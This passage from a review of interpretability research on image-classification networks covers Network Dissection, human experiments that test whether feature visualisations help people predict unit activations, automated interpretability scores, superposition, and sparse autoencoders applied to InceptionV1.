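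The precision scores are less convincing because a vague theme such as "round things" could earn a high score. Each worker invented a theme after seeing the regions and then judged how well the regions fit it. The researchers also did not ask workers to label random directions, which would have tested Szegedy and colleagues' claim directly.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, fixed the list of possible names in advance. They merged several collections of photographs in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most of these, the labels mark the exact pixels. The method scores a unit *k* against a concept *c* in three steps:

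1. It runs the network on all the images and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marks the region *M*ₖ where the activation reaches this threshold.
3. It compares *M*ₖ with the region *L*꜀ that people labelled as the concept, adding up pixels over the images:

IoU = Σ |*M*ₖ ∩ *L*꜀| / Σ |*M*ₖ ∪ *L*꜀|.

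This ratio, *intersection over union*, is 1 if the regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. If a unit is active on 80 pixels, lamps cover 100, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score is 60 / 120 = 0.5. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if its score is above 0.04, and name it after its highest-scoring concept. They measure a whole layer by its *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts its units detect.

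A threshold of 0.04 is low but still well above chance. If the unit's region and the concept cover 100 pixels each, they need to share only eight. A unit active at a random 0.5% of positions would cover about 0.5% of any concept, so it would score at most about 0.005.

The score is also biased against common concepts. A unit's region covers only 0.5% of the positions, so even a perfect detector of something that fills 20% of all pixels would score only 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025. Each of the eleven colour names covers 9% of the pixels on average, so a typical colour detector can score at most about 0.055.

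Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels for the scene network's units with labels written by people. They kept only the units for which raters had accepted a human label. A second group of raters then judged those human labels, which shows how consistently people judge them.

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted human label | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
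| Human labels accepted again | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection's labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic names are useful in layer 5, although raters rejected more than a quarter of them there and most of them in layer 1. Bau and colleagues attribute the layer 1 result to the list of names, which has too few words for simple patterns. A unit that detects something not on the list will score badly, however clear it is to a person. Sometimes a person and the algorithm give the same unit different but reasonable names, as when a person chose "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk".

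Of the network designs compared, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet's objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. This is an encouraging check on the method, because a network given only grey images as input should not have any.

### Rotating the units

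Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 units of the scene network's fifth layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. This rotates the layer's activations but loses no information, because the next layer could undo the rotation and the network would give exactly the same answers. But the full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and partial rotations showed that the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

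This is good evidence that individual units are special in this network. It does not refute what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because they looked only at the images that produced the strongest activations. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of positions, which is enough to include the dogs in the wheel example. An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), shows that for most concepts, the best single unit matched better than the best direction after a random rotation.

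Locatello and colleagues showed that rotating the latent variables of a VAE changes nothing in the data. A classifier differs because it applies ReLU to each unit separately, which favours some axes over others. The alignment of features with these axes can also weaken without hurting accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, left the scene network's accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% against 50.0%) but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

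### Predicting which image activates a unit

Naming a unit does not show that anyone can use the description, so Borowski and colleagues tested whether pictures help people predict what a unit will do. They used feature maps from InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a map strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These *reference images* were either photographs or synthetic images made with a widely used form of activation maximisation. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activates the map more, a task with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

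In the first experiment, ten participants were 82 ± 4% accurate with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% accurate with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. (The margins are two standard errors.) Without reference images, accuracy was close to chance. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72 ± 4% with synthetic images and 91 ± 3% with photographs. With a single strongly activating image instead of 18 references, the scores were 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. Results were also similar whether the researchers had picked the feature maps at random or for their clarity, which partly answers Kriegeskorte's concern.

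This test can fail, and it has a baseline. The results show that synthetic images convey something true about a feature map. The results also undermine a common argument for these images, which is that they isolate what a unit responds to, while photographs include irrelevant details.

However, the task favours photographs. The reference photographs and the correct answer are all among the images that activate the map most strongly, so they are likely to resemble one another in many ways. If all nine references show dogs on grass, a participant can pick the new dog on grass without knowing whether the map responds to the dog, its eyes or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of an explanation is to predict how a network behaves on natural images. That is a fair defence of the task, but succeeding at it does not show that participants know what causes the activation.

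### Predicting what happens when part of the image is covered

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this knowledge more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Both copies show the same subject, so recognising it is not enough to choose correctly.

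323 crowd workers took part, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts. Each of the five conditions has data from 50 workers. The conditions were photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and no references.

| Reference images | Which photograph? (2020, first experiment) | Which covered copy? (2021) |
|---|---|---|
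| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| None | near 50% | 60% |

The references helped only a little, and no kind was clearly better than the others. If people either knew the answer or guessed, 67% accuracy means they knew it in 34% of trials, compared with 20% without references. Simple rules did nearly as well as the participants. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied area.

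The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Part of the difficulty may come from the task, since a square of fixed size often covers several things at once, and participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation. The blurred photographs show exactly which patch matters in each reference image, yet they did not help more than the others, which also suggests that the task was part of the difficulty.

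The study therefore does not support the claim that synthetic images show causes better than other images do. It is weaker evidence that people cannot learn causes from pictures at all, because it tested only 18 units and one kind of change to the image.

### Larger models and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether newer networks have units that are easier to understand. Larger networks might, because they could give each feature its own unit. The researchers reused the choice between two photographs to test 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

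None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all of them, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Accuracy was higher with photographs than with synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both. The results show no sign that size affects interpretability, but the largest network was only about thirteen times the size of the smallest, so they do not rule out an effect in much larger networks.

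A second result matters more for judging the earlier studies. The original test used the ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most and least. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such photographs still activate the unit more than almost all others do, but accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and was close to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

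The researchers checked the distributions of activations and found a smooth decline, with no separate peak at the top to suggest that the strongest images reflect a different kind of behaviour. The reference images, like the top-nine displays of 2013, seem to explain a unit's strongest activations but little of the rest of its range.

### Scores that need no people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could build automatic substitutes for human tests.

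Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced an automated measure called the Machine Interpretability Score. It correlates well with the results of human experiments. According to the project's page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, it also ranks the models in the same order as people did in 2023. The researchers then confirmed its predictions in a new experiment with people.

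An automatic score can be no better than the human test it is meant to predict. If it predicts how well people do with the most extreme photographs, a high score does not mean that they would do well with ordinary ones. This matters more if designers train networks to raise the score, because a network could then improve only on the most extreme photographs.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard automatic procedure for language models, in which one language model reads examples of a feature's activations and proposes an explanation. A scoring step then measures how well that explanation predicts new activations. This resembles Borowski and colleagues' test, with a model in place of the participant. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead describes a method that converts a feature's example images into a numerical description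 of their meaning, then uses it to compute how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several themes. The study compares these measures with human judgements.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units respond to more than one concept, so no single name is correct. Researchers call these units *polysemantic*. Bau and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and Yosinski and colleagues' channel for dog faces also responded to flowers. Network Dissection does not penalise such units much, because it records only the best match. A unit that responded equally to 20 concepts of the same size, and outlined each perfectly, would score 1/20 = 0.05 for each and still count as a detector.

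The main explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents features as combinations of units, which would let it have more features than units. Suppose a layer has two units. A cat's face produces the activations (1, 0), a car produces (0, 1) and a flower produces (0.71, 0.71). The first unit responds to cats and flowers, and the second to cars and flowers, but each of the three directions has a single meaning.

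The rotation experiment, in which directions did worse than units, tested only random directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automatic index to search for interpretable directions, and found some that were more interpretable than single units. These were often combinations of only a few units. Both results can be true if most directions are meaningless, many units are partly meaningful, and the clearest features lie in a few particular directions between the units.

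### Sparse autoencoders

To find such directions, researchers have returned to sparse coding. A *sparse autoencoder* describes the activations *x* at one position of an image as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,

where *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a learned direction and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of that feature. Training works as in Olshausen and Field's model, with the sum of the strengths as the penalty, but an encoder computes the strengths in one pass.

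In the two-unit example, the activations (1, 1) could mean a cat and a car, each with a strength of 1, or one flower with a strength of 1.41. The flower has the lower penalty, so the autoencoder represents the activations as a flower. This is usually right if cats and cars rarely appear at the same position, but wrong when they do.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. To see what a feature responds to, she sampled photographs from ten equal intervals of activation between zero and the feature's maximum. This avoids relying only on the strongest examples, a weakness the 2023 experiments had exposed.

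One feature in the second layer responds to a gradient in brightness. Earlier researchers could not categorise the unit that contributes most to it. The autoencoder split that unit's behaviour into brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrasts and more complex patterns. In a later layer, it split a detector of furry boundaries into one feature for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

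Earlier work had found a family of units in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle, with some angles missing. The best evidence comes from Gorton's test of her features on artificial curves, drawn at many angles and radii. Some features matched the known units, and others responded to the missing angles. The test doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a photograph, and a feature that responded to curves at every angle would have failed it.

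One unit responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Someone who believed that the network really uses double curves could have preferred the weaker penalty.

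Gorton presents her results as examples, not as systematic evidence that autoencoder features are clearer than units. She did not test them with people. In two of the five layers, she used only one of the parallel branches, and she later found that many features are spread across several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines this question further and names automated interpretability as a next step. The tests in this section could be applied to autoencoder features with little change. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for checking explanations, already treats neurons, directions and autoencoder features alike, as any number computed from the input.

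### Names, predictions and causes

Zhou and colleagues' labels and Network Dissection measure whether a unit matches a word, while the experiments with pairs of photographs measure whether a person can predict the unit's response. Covering part of a photograph tests what causes that response. To test what the unit itself causes, one can change its activation and measure the effect on the output. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) combines this method with the names Network Dissection gives to units.

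These criteria can give different answers for the same unit. Borowski and colleagues report that participants often chose correctly even for feature maps whose images puzzled the researchers. People can evidently match colours or textures they cannot name. A unit's responses can also be hard to predict even when the unit has a name. The label "dog" may describe the images that activate a unit most strongly without explaining why the unit responds more to one ordinary photograph than to another.

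The criteria also rank networks differently. ResNet had clearly more unique detectors than GoogLeNet in 2017, but no network scored higher than GoogLeNet in the 2023 experiments. The studies used different versions of ResNet and different measures. The number of unique detectors is a total for a whole layer, so it can rise simply because the layer has more units. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found many more detectors, although accuracy on scenes fell slightly. The prediction score is an average over units, so adding units of the same quality would leave it unchanged.

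The least settled question is whether the units people understand are the ones that matter for the network's performance. Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ari Morcos and others suggesting that easily understood units play a smaller role than the rest. Zhou and colleagues' scene network gives some reason to doubt this, because the objects its units detected were mostly those that help tell scenes apart. But that is a correlation across kinds of object. Testing the units themselves would mean switching off equal numbers of easily understood units and other units, matched for activity, and comparing how much accuracy the network loses.
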